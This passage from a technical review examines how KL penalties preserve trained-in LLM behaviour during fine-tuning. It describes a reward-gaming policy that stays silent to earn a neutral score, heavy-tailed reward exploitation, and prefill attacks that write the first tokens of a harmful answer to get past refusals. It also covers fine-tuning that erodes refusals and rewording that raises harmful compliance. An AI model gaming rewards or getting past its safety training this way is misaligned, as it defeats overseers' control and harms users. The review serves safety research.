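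Kruzhilov's remedy is to divide the loss by β and subtract a constant. This keeps the same optimum but makes the initial gradient coefficient 1/2 for every β, so the learning rate alone sets the size of the first steps.

### DualLoop-DPO

Chai's method, DualLoop-DPO, adjusts β during training with two feedback rules. The fast one raises β on batches where the model is uncertain:

β = β_base × (1 + 4H)

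where H is a measure of the batch's entropy. The slow one tracks a moving average of the KL and updates the base value:

new β_base = β_base × exp[0.01 × (KL − 0.04) / 0.04]

β_base starts at 0.1 and stays between 0.05 and 2. The slow rule makes no change when the KL is within 10% of its target of 0.04.

The slow rule raises β when drift is too high, which follows the usual account and contradicts the abstract. If high β caused drift, the rule would make drift worse. When KL is twice the target, the slow rule raises β_base by only 1% per update, whereas the fast rule can multiply β by five in one step if H ranges from 0 to 1.

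Chai trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 300 preference pairs for 120 steps, with one random seed. Two language models then judged the answers to 200 prompts. They preferred DualLoop-DPO to the original model in 87.0% of comparisons, to DPO with β fixed at 0.2 in 86.3%, and to DPO with a β that followed a fixed schedule in 86.0%. Removing the moving average lowered the win rate from 86% to 78%, and removing the fast rule lowered it to 80%.

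DualLoop-DPO won about 91% of comparisons with two other methods that adapt β when GPT-4o-mini was the judge, but about 64% when Gemini 2.0 Flash was.

These results don't establish that the feedback caused the improvement. The fixed β of 0.2 was the best of the three values tested and also the highest, so a fixed value of 0.3 or 0.5 might have done better. In an earlier test on 50 prompts, the fixed-β model beat the original model 92% of the time according to one judge and 84% according to the other, so DualLoop-DPO's 87.0% win rate against the original is no improvement.

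The safety results are worse. On prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset, the judges found DualLoop-DPO's answers safer than the original model's only 30.5% of the time, but preferred them to the fixed-β model's 83.3% of the time. Every DPO variant did worse than the original model on this test. Chai doesn't report the final KLs or say whether the controller measured KL on stored or fresh answers, so it is unclear whether the models missed the drift target or met it and became less safe anyway.

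## Which prompts and tokens the penalty covers

Measured drift depends on the text used to compare the two models. A fine-tuned model can be nearly identical to its reference on mathematics problems and very different on requests for medical advice. A developer therefore has to choose which prompts to compute the penalty on, and can also weight some tokens more heavily than others.

### Task prompts and anchor prompts

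Most of the methods described so far compute the penalty on the task's own prompts, because training already runs the model on them. But the model is supposed to change on those prompts, so the penalty opposes the learning the developer wants. It affects other behaviour only indirectly, through shared weights.

The alternative is to compute the penalty on anchor prompts, which come from outside the task data. Each training step then uses two batches, one for the task loss and one for the penalty.

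Extending the earlier toy example shows the difference. Suppose the task requires three numbers, a, b and c, to add up to 4. The number b also controls how the model responds to harmful requests, and c controls some other behaviour that the developer hasn't thought of. All three start at zero, and the two behaviours drift by b²/2 and c²/2 nats. With β = 1, gradient descent gives these results.

| Penalty computed on | a + b + c | Drift in b (nats) | Drift in c (nats) |
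| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 4 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Task prompts | 2 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Anchor prompts for b | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Anchor prompts for b and c | 4 | 0 | 0 |

When applied to task prompts, the penalty blocks half of the learning and still lets both behaviours drift. Anchoring b lets the model learn the whole task without changing its response to harmful requests. However, c then makes up for part of b's lost contribution, so the drift in the forgotten behaviour more than doubles.

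The example favors anchor prompts because a alone can solve the task. If the training data include harmful answers, the task loss acts directly on b and the two goals conflict.

### InstructGPT: changing the text worked better than raising β

As mentioned earlier, OpenAI's researchers recovered more of InstructGPT's lost benchmark scores by adding pretraining text than by raising β. Their KL penalty covered only customers' prompts, with β = 0.02. The added term rewards the model for predicting the pretraining text:

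reward − β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + γ log π(pretraining text)

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* gives these scores for the 175-billion-parameter models, with a few worked examples in each prompt.

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | Reinforcement learning with KL penalty | With pretraining text added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SQuADv2, reading comprehension | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
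| DROP, reading comprehension | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

Adding pretraining text reversed less of the loss when prompts had no worked examples. The DROP score fell from 27.5 to 13.1 and recovered only to 15.2. A model with supervised training alone scored 15.8, so reinforcement learning was probably not the main cause of that loss.

The researchers compared the two remedies on a 1.3-billion-parameter model. Raising β to 2.0, a hundred times the default, did not restore performance on SQuADv2 and DROP, but a γ of 20 or more did. They chose γ = 27.8 for all model sizes and used eight pretraining examples per reinforcement learning episode, which doubled the training time. The KL penalty still helped answer quality. Even with pretraining text included, human ratings were poor at β = 0 and β = 2, and best at around 0.01 to 0.02.

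This comparison changed both the text and the type of loss, so it doesn't show how well a KL penalty on pretraining text would have worked. Adding the text also brought back some unwanted behavior. On TruthfulQA, the 1.3-billion-parameter model gave true answers 31% of the time before fine-tuning, 55% after reinforcement learning, and 30% when that training included pretraining text. The largest model's rate fell much less, from 76% to 71%.

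### Anchoring on a small alignment dataset

Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues (2025) tested anchor prompts directly in *Selective Generalization*. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice, which normally makes a model misaligned on unrelated questions too. They wanted to teach the model the bad medical advice without changing anything else. The advice stood in for any behaviour that is useful in one context and dangerous in others.

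To protect the rest of the model's behaviour, they had about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers, less than a quarter of the amount of task data. They compared seven ways of using such data, including:

- mixing the examples into the training data, with or without extra weight
- a reverse-KL penalty on the examples
- DPO on pairs of aligned and misaligned answers
- keeping the model's internal activations on the examples close to the original ones

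A language model scored the answers from 0 to 100, and an answer counted as aligned if it scored at least 80. Simply mixing in the examples slightly reduced alignment on general questions. Giving them extra weight improved alignment but made the model worse at the medical task. The KL penalty and DPO gave the best trade-offs, although neither removed the trade-off entirely. Azarbal and colleagues report that another group independently found that a KL penalty worked better than mixing on the same medical data.

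The same 300 examples probably worked much better in a KL penalty than as training data because Qwen3-8B had not written the answers. Training on them teaches the model to imitate the dataset, in which some answers were better than a rejected alternative but not especially good. The KL penalty uses the examples only to compare the two models' predictions, so it preserves the original model's predictions even where the written answer is poor.

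Mixing would come much closer to a KL penalty if the reference model wrote the answers. The average cross-entropy on its samples is

E[−log π(y)] = KL(π_ref‖π) + entropy of π_ref

The entropy doesn't depend on the model being trained, so minimising this loss is the same as minimising the forward KL, but with more noise. The experiment did not include this version of mixing.

### How closely anchor prompts must match the behaviour

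The second experiment in *Selective Generalization* used a small Gemma model and problems about greatest common divisors. In some examples, the user proposed an answer and asked the model to confirm it. The proposed answers were always correct, so the model learned to agree. It then confirmed wrong answers, including on questions about medicine and capital cities, even when it could answer the question correctly by itself.

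In the anchor data, the assistant corrected false claims about capital cities. A KL penalty on these examples looked promising, as did matching internal activations, but the results varied widely across six random seeds. Of the kinds of anchor data compared, only examples about greatest common divisors reduced false agreement on greatest-common-divisor problems.

They explored this further with an artificial task, using mixing instead of a KL penalty. A Gemma model learned to give a colour for each combination of a point and a trigger word. The words came from categories such as foods, animals and emotions. They then reversed the colours for words expressing positive emotions, and accuracy on every other category fell to zero.

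Adding examples with one word from another category usually taught the model the right colours for that word and little else. Adding five words from one category often improved accuracy in other categories too. Negative emotions, the closest category to the one being changed, were the hardest to protect. Accuracy on them improved slowly even when they were in the added data, and the gains rarely spread. Adding a single example string restored much of the accuracy on random strings.

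Anchor prompts therefore seem to work better when they resemble the behaviour they are meant to protect, and a behaviour seems harder to protect when it resembles the task.

### Removing conflicting gradients

When the task data directly conflict with the anchor prompts, a penalty produces a compromise. Suppose harmful training examples contribute a loss of (b − 4)²/2, which is lowest at b = 4. Adding an anchor penalty of b²/2 moves the minimum to b = 2, and more harmful data would move it back towards 4.

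Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, avoid this compromise by editing the task gradient. At each step, the method computes a gradient g_task from the task loss and a gradient g_anchor from the forward KL on safety prompts. If their dot product is negative, a step that improves the task would increase the drift, so the method removes the conflicting part:

g′ = g_task − [(g_task · g_anchor) / |g_anchor|²] g_anchor

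The update then uses g′ + ρ g_anchor, with ρ = 1 by default. In the example, b moves away from zero on the first step, when the KL gradient is still zero. After that, the projection removes the pull towards 4 and the anchor gradient brings b back towards zero. Stronger task gradients can't overcome this, so the method is closer to a constraint than a penalty.

Yi and colleagues measured the conflict between the two gradients at different shares of harmful examples in the user's data. The average cosine similarity was 0.02 with no harmful examples, −0.05 with 25% and −0.16 with 100%. They then trained Gemma-3-4B on 1,000 examples, most of them film reviews to classify by sentiment, and used 100 safety examples as anchors. The harmful score is the percentage of unsafe answers to 1,000 harmful prompts.

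| Method | Harmful score, 5% harmful data | Harmful score, 25% harmful data | Task accuracy, 25% harmful data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 34.9 | 53.8 | 94.0 |
| Mixing in safety examples | 3.1 | 37.5 | 94.3 |
| SafeGrad | 3.3 | 4.2 | 93.9 |

Both the projection and the KL loss seem to contribute. With 20% harmful data, mixing gave a harmful score of 32.7, projection with ordinary cross-entropy on the safety examples gave 11.7, and projection with the KL loss gave 4.4. The main experiments don't test the KL loss without projection, so a plain anchor penalty with a well-chosen weight might have done nearly as well. The full method used almost four times as much GPU memory-time as ordinary fine-tuning.

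With only ten safety examples, the KL loss brought the harmful score down to 4.6, compared with 31.5 for cross-entropy. The safety examples, the harmful training data and the test prompts all came from versions of the same dataset, BeaverTails, so the result shows only that a few anchor prompts can protect a behaviour they represent well.

In the sycophancy experiment, Azarbal and colleagues also found that gradient projection gave the best balance, with the same caution about noisy results.

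### Stronger limits on the first tokens

A penalty can also treat the tokens within an answer differently. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) argues that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer, such as the opening of a refusal, and that fine-tuning can undo it by changing those same tokens. The paper's method limits how far training can raise the probability of each token in the data. It multiplies the usual cross-entropy gradient by

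w_t = 2σ(β_t × log [π_ref(y_t) / π(y_t)])

This weight is 1 at the start and shrinks as the new model gives the token more probability than the reference does. A larger β_t makes it shrink sooner. The researchers set β_t to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest.

| Rise in a token's probability | First token | Tokens 2 to 5 | Later tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
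| Tenfold | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.89 |
| Hundredfold | 0.18 | 0.0002 | 0.77 |

The method therefore protects the opening of the answer and barely constrains the rest. After training on 100 harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat complied with 88.9% of harmful requests under ordinary fine-tuning and 4.6% under this method. Ordinary fine-tuning on harmless dialogue summaries raised compliance from 1.5% to 23.4%, while this method raised it to 3.2% with almost the same summary quality. The method reduced task performance more on school mathematics, where accuracy rose from 25.5% to 37.4% instead of 41.7%. Gemma-1.1-7B showed no such reduction.

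A penalty that protects only the opening tokens doesn't fix a weakness the original Llama model already has. If an attacker writes the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the original model continues it 42.1% of the time, and with 40 tokens this rises to 57.0%. A fine-tuned model that matches the original perfectly would have the same weakness.

This weakness also affects penalties computed on harmful training answers. Once the text contains the start of a harmful answer, the reference model is less likely to refuse, so staying close to it gives less protection.

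### Limits on safety-related words

Later methods choose tokens by their meaning instead of their position. In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) compared a chat model with its base model on harmful prompts and selected the 50 tokens whose probability had risen most in the chat model, including "I", "cannot" and "assistant". Raising the scores of these tokens in the base model cut the share of successful attacks from 33.5% to 0.5%, while raising the scores of 50 random tokens had almost no effect.

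Their method, PACT, applies a KL penalty to the model's probabilities for these tokens at every position in the answer and leaves the rest of the vocabulary to the task loss. To reduce the problem with harmful openings, PACT also uses the reference model's predictions given only the answer so far, without the prompt. With PACT, attacks across four model families succeeded 5.75% to 9.27% of the time on one benchmark and 13.5% to 29.5% on another, and task accuracy was close to that of ordinary fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues found that a KL penalty on the whole vocabulary either protected safety poorly or prevented the model from learning the task.

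PACT's penalty gives extra weight to the most safety-related tokens in the reference distribution but not in the new model's distribution. As a result, the penalty isn't lowest when the model matches the reference, and it pushes the model to use those tokens more. *Guardrails in Logit Space* (2026) takes a similar approach but limits how much the raw scores change for a predefined list of safety tokens.

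A short word list suits refusals because they tend to use the same phrases. A list for honesty, or for good judgement about when to ask a question, would be much harder to write.

### Uncertain tokens: freeing them or holding them

Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025), in *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, weaken the penalty where the reference model is uncertain. They trained a small GPT-2 model to add numbers of up to seven digits, then used reinforcement learning to teach it eight. Most failures came from a few critical tokens, where the model had to copy the extra digit and was unusually unsure. They multiplied each token's penalty by

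[(H_max − H) / H_max]^k

where H is the entropy of the reference model's next-token distribution and H_max is its largest possible value. With k = 150, the model learned faster than with the standard penalty. Values from 10 to 500 gave a slight advantage, and performance collapsed at 10,000.

This weighting keeps the penalty strong where the reference model is confident and weakens it where the model is uncertain, which could be risky for refusals. Suppose the reference model gives probability 0.9 to a first token that leads to refusal and 0.1 to one that leads to compliance. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and k = 150, the penalty there would have only 1.4% of its normal strength. At a refusal probability of 0.999, it would have 90%. So the penalty would do little to preserve borderline refusals. Vassoyan and colleagues tested only addition, and they expect the best k to differ on other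 problems.

*Entropy-KL Divergence-based Token Masking* does the opposite, removing high-entropy and high-KL tokens from the task loss and applying the KL penalty only to them. It selects the top 20% of tokens by each measure, or roughly 27% of the text in total because the two groups overlap. It also rewards entropy on these tokens.

After training with token selection on 3,000 mathematics examples, Qwen3-8B averaged 43.1% on four competition benchmarks, compared with 39.1% after ordinary fine-tuning. Applying the task loss and both regularisers to every token gave about 40.5%. Selecting 40% of tokens by each measure instead of 20% made the smaller Qwen3-4B perform much worse, probably because too little of the answer was left to learn from.

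The two methods treat uncertain tokens differently because they have different aims. Vassoyan and colleagues want the model to try something new at those tokens, whereas the masking method is meant to keep the model's answers varied for later reinforcement learning. Neither was tested on refusals. Token weights can't replace anchor prompts, since they only redistribute the penalty within text that training already uses.

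### Choosing anchor prompts for behaviour nobody listed

A KL penalty needs prompts but no correct answers, because the reference model supplies the target. Developers can therefore draw anchor prompts from a large unlabelled pool, such as past user requests or general web text, and have the reference model write the replies. Fresh prompts at every step cover more than a small fixed set. If a behaviour matters on one prompt in 10,000, a random set of 300 has a 3% chance of including one. Drawing eight new prompts at each of 1,000 steps raises the chance to 55%, although a single appearance would barely affect training.

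Random sampling alone will miss much rare behaviour, so it makes sense to add prompts where drift is most likely. One way to find them is to fine-tune once without a penalty, measure the KL on a large pool of prompts, and add the prompts with the highest KL to the anchor set. It may be worth repeating this after the anchored run because, as in the toy example, protecting one behaviour can move the drift to another.

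Prompts close to the task deserve particular attention, since nearby behaviour was the hardest to protect in the colour experiment. Penalising changes on these prompts also has the greatest drawback, because it can block useful improvements. Training on greatest common divisors improved the Gemma model's modular arithmetic, and an anchor on general arithmetic prompts would have worked against that improvement. The developer has to decide which nearby changes they want.

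A developer can estimate how well an anchor set protects behaviour that nobody listed by dividing the set into categories, leaving one out of training, and measuring both drift and behaviour on that category. Repeating this for each category shows how well the protection extends to omitted categories. The estimate will probably be optimistic, because the listed categories are likely to resemble one another more than they resemble a behaviour that nobody foresaw.

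## What a small average divergence guarantees

Suppose the penalty works and the measured drift is small. Pinsker's inequality then limits how much the model's behaviour can have changed. For any event that an answer either shows or doesn't show, such as a refusal,

|π(event) − π_ref(event)| ≤ √(KL/2)

This holds for either direction of the KL.

| KL per answer (nats) | Largest possible change in any probability |
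| --- | --- |
| 0.0002 | 0.01 |
| 0.02 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 (no limit) |

At a divergence of 0.02 nats, a model that used to refuse a request 99% of the time must still refuse it at least 89% of the time. At 2 nats, the bound allows any change in the refusal rate, and a sharper inequality for large divergences still allows a change of up to 93 percentage points.

These limits are for whole answers, so a drift of 0.01 nats per token over 200 tokens counts as 2 nats.

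A change of 0.1 in probability is also large for a rare event. Under the exact limit at 0.02 nats, something the reference model does once in 1,000 answers can become 12 times as common, and something it does once in a million can rise to about once in 350.

### A lost behaviour that barely moves the average

Training code usually averages the KL over prompts. Pinsker's bound still applies to this average, as Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) show in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*. An average KL of 0.02 nats limits the change in the average refusal rate to 0.1, but the refusal rate on a single prompt can change far more.

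Suppose refusal flips from 99% to 1% on one prompt in 1,000 and nothing else changes. The KL on that prompt is

0.01 log(0.01/0.99) + 0.99 log(0.99/0.01) = 4.5 nats

That averages 0.0045 nats over all the prompts. If the code also averages over 200 tokens, the logged value is about 0.00002. A model trained with a target of 0.02 nats per answer could lose four such behaviours completely and still meet the target.

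A small average divergence limits the share of prompts on which the model can change a lot. If the average is 0.02 nats, at most 1% of prompts can have a divergence of 2 nats or more. This is reassuring for common behaviour, but harmful requests may make up less than 1% of prompts, and an attacker who finds one that works can send it repeatedly.

A penalty on average divergence has the same weakness as a limit on it, because a prompt's rarity reduces its contributions to the average reward and the penalty by the same factor. In the closed-form optimum, the refusal rate falls from 99% to 1% on any prompt, however rare, where complying gets 9.2β more reward than refusing, or 0.92 when β = 0.1.

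### Prompts that the average leaves out

The average doesn't include drift on prompts outside the measured set. Latif and colleagues used GRPO with a KL penalty to train VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, to refuse harmful requests. Every training prompt began with safety instructions, and the test prompts omitted them. The logged KL stayed below about 0.0019 nats per token, but that value could not bound how much the model's behaviour changed on prompts without the instructions.

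The small average divergence was a weak guarantee even for the training prompts. Answers averaged about 750 tokens, so 0.0019 nats per token is about 1.4 nats per answer. Pinsker's inequality then limits the total variation distance only to 0.84, out of a maximum of 1. The logged value was also not an accurate KL, because the code sampled answers at a temperature of 0.7 but computed their probabilities at a temperature of 1.

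For a small change u in the model's weights, the KL is approximately ½uᵀFu. The matrix F, the Fisher information, measures how strongly each direction of change affects the outputs on the measured prompts. A change that doesn't affect those outputs gives a KL of zero, even if it alters the outputs on other prompts.

One alternative is to pull each weight back towards its starting value, regardless of the prompts. Latif and colleagues added such a pull to evolution strategies, a method that tries random weight changes instead of computing gradients. The share of unsafe output was 13.8% without the pull and 9.9% with it, in one training run of each. Keeping the weights close to their starting values guarantees similar behaviour only with a known limit on how sharply behaviour can change with the weights, which they did not estimate.

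### Heavy-tailed reward errors

The penalty is also meant to limit exploitation of a faulty reward, but a small KL does not guarantee this. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the measured reward as the true value plus an error. They prove that if the measured reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, some policies reach an arbitrarily high measured reward at an arbitrarily small KL. If the true value is light-tailed, it stays about the same under these policies as under the reference model.

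A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−ax). Huge errors are then rare, but common enough to exploit. If the probability of errors above a threshold t is raised to 1/t, the average reward goes up by about 1 or more, and the KL is roughly (1/t) log [1/P(error > t)]. The table compares a heavy tail, where P(error > t) = 1/t³, with an exponential tail, where it is e^(−t).

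| Threshold t | KL with heavy tail (nats) | KL with exponential tail (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.082 | 0.94 |
| 10,000 | 0.0017 | 1.00 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00003 | 1.00 |

With the heavy tail, the same gain in reward requires almost no average divergence. The policy behaves like the reference model except on one answer in t, so its true value hardly improves.

With light tails, a small KL allows only a small rise in measured reward. If the error is also independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty makes the true value grow without bound. Independence is a demanding assumption. If a reward model scores very good and very bad answers perfectly but makes large random errors on ordinary ones, selecting for ever higher scores can pick ordinary answers that the model overrates, even though its errors average zero at every level of quality.

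Kwa and colleagues found little sign of heavy tails in two open reward models. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, scored 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model, and the scores looked roughly normally distributed. An adversarial search found token sequences with higher scores, but the chat model gave them almost no probability. Using the best one for 1% of answers would add 13.35 nats of divergence from the chat model and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, so it can't rule out heavy tails.

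A bounded reward can't be heavy-tailed. With a grader that gives 0 or 1, Pinsker's inequality limits the rise in average reward to √(KL/2), so a small divergence can't produce a large rise. Clipping an unbounded reward also prevents this, but it can introduce a new error. For example, a trading agent with clipped rewards would have no reason to avoid an enormous loss more than a large one if both exceed the clipping limit.

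A reader of *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, an online post about the result, objected that such extreme rewards would have to occur during training, where developers could easily spot them as outliers. The authors accepted the criticism and now call it "difficult" rather than "impossible" to detect the problem from the policy's actions. They remain concerned about future training methods whose rewards people can't inspect.

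Other work tries to repair the reward. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that a KL limit restricts how far a policy can follow a faulty reward but does not make the reward more accurate. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains a reward model to avoid overestimating answers. Policies trained on it without a KL penalty performed well at a large KL, so a small KL is not necessary for good results either.

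### A reference model that imitates a trusted source

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, question whether keeping a policy near a base language model, which imitates human text, also keeps it near what a trusted person would do. Suppose the person never takes some action, but the imitator takes it 1% of the time because its training data don't rule the action out. The person's KL from the imitator is only 0.01 nats. A policy identical to the imitator has a KL of zero from it, but an infinite KL from the person.

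Their main theorem concerns an idealised imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about the person and gives shorter programs more weight. Each hypothesis has a variant that behaves identically until some new event happens and then pursues near-maximal reward. The two fit past data equally well. If the variant's program is 20 bits longer, the imitator gives it at least 2⁻²⁰ of the original's weight. A policy that follows the variant after the event therefore incurs a total penalty of at most 20 log 2 = 13.9 nats over all its later actions. More training data helps extremely slowly, because there are still simple events that have never happened.

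In an experiment, Cohen and colleagues used the base model Mixtral-8x7B as the reference. The policy played a teacher in a written conversation, Mixtral played the student, and the reward was how positive the student's replies sounded. The researchers couldn't find a fixed penalty weight that worked, so they built a policy that could not exceed a total KL budget for each 256-token conversation.

With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to stay silent. The student was then silent too, which earned a neutral score of 0.5 each time. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more turns. With 10 nats, it was silent only part of the time. GPT-3.5-turbo preferred the original model's teaching to the trained policy's in 88.7% of comparisons at 20 nats and 84.7% at 10.

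Pinsker's inequality gives no useful bound at 10 or 20 nats, so a large change in behaviour is not surprising. Most of the policy's KL came from the first few replies. Once the transcript contained several blank turns, Mixtral itself assigned high probability to more of them, so further silence added almost no KL. In longer conversations with the same limit on total KL, silence was at least as frequent, although the KL per token was lower. Developers should therefore track total KL as well as KL per token.

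Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 (about e¹⁰) real conversations would go this way. If they are right, the policy was further from the human data than from Mixtral. Their estimate is a guess, though, and web text may contain many broken transcripts. They also acknowledge that current systems are too weak to test the full theorem. The experiment supports the claim that a policy can reach simple, unusual behaviour with only a small divergence from the reference model, but not the claim that the best strategy for gaining reward is usually simple.

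Online replies to Cohen, Hutter and colleagues disputed how general the problem is. One reader argued that if past rewards are a good guide to a new situation, past normal behaviour probably is too. Another replied that rewards apply to a wider range of situations, since a person can recognise a won chess game or a cure for malaria without being able to produce the steps that lead to it. A third compared the result to adversarial images and suggested checking whether text looks normal both token by token and in summary. Nobody in the discussion tested this.

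The argument is weaker when the aim is to preserve the reference model's own refusals, because the reference is then the standard itself rather than a stand-in for someone else. It still matters if the reference model's rare answers are unsafe, since a policy can make them common while incurring the penalty only once.

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis gives it. If three hypotheses give an action probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0, the imitator gives it 0. As long as the plausible hypotheses include the true one, the policy's KL from this imitator is at least its KL from the trusted person, so limiting the first also limits the second. The imitator's probabilities no longer add up to one, and the remainder is the probability that the system asks a human for help. Nobody knows how to compute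 such an imitator for a large model, and the paper does not test one.

### Chi-squared and other divergences

The chi-squared divergence penalises large increases in probability much more heavily than KL does:

χ²(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(y)²/π_ref(y) − 1

In the heavy-tailed example, the chi-squared divergence is about 100 at t = 100 and 10,000 at t = 10,000, so it rises as the KL falls. For any reward with a standard deviation of σ under the reference model, the average reward can change by at most σ√χ². Chi-squared also limits rare events more tightly. For small, evenly spread changes, a chi-squared of 0.04 is about as strict as a KL of 0.02 nats, but the probability of a one-in-a-million event can rise only to one in 5,000 under the chi-squared limit, compared with one in 350 under the KL limit.

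Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) address catastrophic Goodhart in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* using Rényi divergences, a family that includes KL at order 1 and log(1 + χ²) at order 2. They prove that, for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, limiting a Rényi divergence of any order above 1 on each prompt keeps the gain in measured reward finite. In experiments with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, they created heavy tails artificially by raising rewards to powers of up to 10. Under KL, the training reward and a stronger reward model's scores then no longer rose together consistently, while divergences of higher order kept them better aligned.

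*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proves that a chi-squared penalty can guarantee an improvement in the true reward. The penalty compares how often the fine-tuned and reference policies reach each state-action pair, and the paper uses an extra network to estimate it. In tests with exploitable rewards, the chi-squared penalty often achieved a higher true reward than a KL penalty and was less sensitive to its coefficient. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) gives the required weight as σ√(1 − r²), where σ is the measured reward's standard deviation and r is its correlation with the true reward, both under the reference policy. The weight is 0.44σ for r = 0.9 and 0.87σ for r = 0.5, but a developer rarely knows r.

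A stricter divergence can also block useful learning. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) raises this concern before arguing that chi-squared suits training on stored answers. Chi-squared is also harder to estimate, because the average depends on π/π_ref, which can reach the tens of thousands for a long answer. Like reverse KL, it penalizes the loss of uncommon answers lightly. Losing an answer that the reference model gave 10% of the time adds only 0.11 to the divergence.

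Total variation, the quantity that Pinsker's inequality bounds, would be a poor replacement for KL divergence. A total variation limit of 0.1 would let the policy move 10% of its probability to an answer that the reference model never gives, which any finite limit on KL would prevent.

### Limits on every prompt

A limit of 0.02 nats on every prompt would prevent the flip from 99% to 1%, because refusal could fall only to about 96%. Task prompts would need a looser limit so the model could still learn. Checking every prompt also requires many sampled answers, since even the k3 estimator needed about 200 in the toy model to get within 10% of the true KL.

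An easier check is to log the average KL over the 1% of prompts where it is highest. In the flip example, this is 0.45 nats, a hundred times the overall average. Noisy estimates inflate this figure, so the developer should measure the KL on those prompts again with newly sampled answers.

The strictest option is to cap the ratio π/π_ref for every answer. With a cap of 2, no event can become more than twice as likely, so rare harmful answers stay rare. But a model that starts with a 1.5% chance of answering a question correctly could never exceed 3%.

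Developers can also prepare a model for drift before later fine-tuning. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) trains for good rewards across all policies within a given average KL of the current one, so that a small drift later should do less damage. Below a certain KL, models that moved further during this safety training scored higher on safety after later fine-tuning.

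### Testing the behaviour directly

If a tester thinks to try the affected kind of request, a handful of answers will reveal a drop in refusals from 99% to 1%. Finding the drop by chance is harder, because if that kind of request makes up one in 1,000 prompts, a tester needs a random sample of about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of including one.

Testing a model with one answer per prompt can give a misleading measure of its safety. When Latif and colleagues did this, the GRPO model looked 3.0 percentage points less safe than the original in one run and 5.5 points safer in another. With eight answers per prompt, the difference was 0.2 points. Results also depend on how the prompts are worded. Qwen2.5-3B complied with 28.2% of harmful requests as originally written and 94.3% after the researchers reworded them to misrepresent the situation.

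Behaviour that occurs once in a million answers needs a different method. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) samples from a second model trained to show the behaviour more often, then corrects for the difference in probability between the two models. If the second model produces only one form of the behaviour, the estimate can miss the others, and one of the penalties tested failed to prevent this narrowing. The developer must also specify in advance which behaviour to look for.

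## Measured effects on trained-in behaviour

A small divergence from the reference model guarantees little about any single behaviour, so only experiments can show what a reference-model penalty preserves. The experiments in this section fine-tune a model, usually with and without a penalty, and then test it on things the new task didn't teach.

### Emergent misalignment

Training on narrow harmful data can make a model misbehave on unrelated questions, which is known as emergent misalignment. Kaczér and colleagues caused it with four datasets, one of insecure code and three of subtly harmful legal, medical and security advice. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for one epoch on 5,400 examples from each, with and without a KL penalty of λ = 0.1. They computed the penalty on the harmful examples and used no anchor prompts.

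They then asked the model eight open-ended questions, each in three formats. GPT-4o-mini scored the answers from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence, and an answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. They used another 30 questions from each dataset's domain to measure how well the model had learned the narrow behaviour. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers.

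| Training data | General questions, no penalty | General questions, λ = 0.1 | Same domain, no penalty | Same domain, λ = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code | 4.01 | 0.38 | 51.60 | 25.69 |
| Legal | 25.29 | 2.21 | 22.73 | 8.73 |
| Medical | 19.75 | 1.58 | 51.73 | 35.77 |
| Security | 26.25 | 2.04 | 16.83 | 6.57 |

The penalty removed 90% to 92% of the general misalignment, but also 31% to 62% of the misaligned answers in the training domain. Kaczér and colleagues count the second reduction as a drawback because giving bad advice is the task being trained, as in *Selective Generalization*.

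Under 3% of the penalised models' answers to the general questions were incoherent, compared with 11% to 23% without the penalty. A 32-billion-parameter model gave similar results. After fine-tuning on legal data, for example, its general misalignment was 40.83% without the penalty and 5.83% with it.

Each figure comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little. For legal data at λ = 0.1, for example, the researchers' sweep over λ gives 2.96% instead of 2.21%. The general questions don't test whether the model refuses harmful requests. The protection may not last, since Kaczér and colleagues cite work by Soligo and colleagues in which a little training without the penalty was enough for misalignment to spread.

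### The best weight depended on the dataset

The sweep over λ shows how much the choice of weight matters. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers for two of the four datasets.

| λ | Code: general | Code: same domain | Legal: general | Legal: same domain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4.01 | 51.60 | 25.29 | 22.73 |
| 0.01 | 1.08 | 52.50 | 23.50 | 22.10 |
| 0.03 | 0.54 | 50.23 | 18.38 | 19.57 |
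| 0.1 | 0.38 | 25.69 | 2.96 | 9.20 |
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 7.46 | 0.04 | 0.63 |

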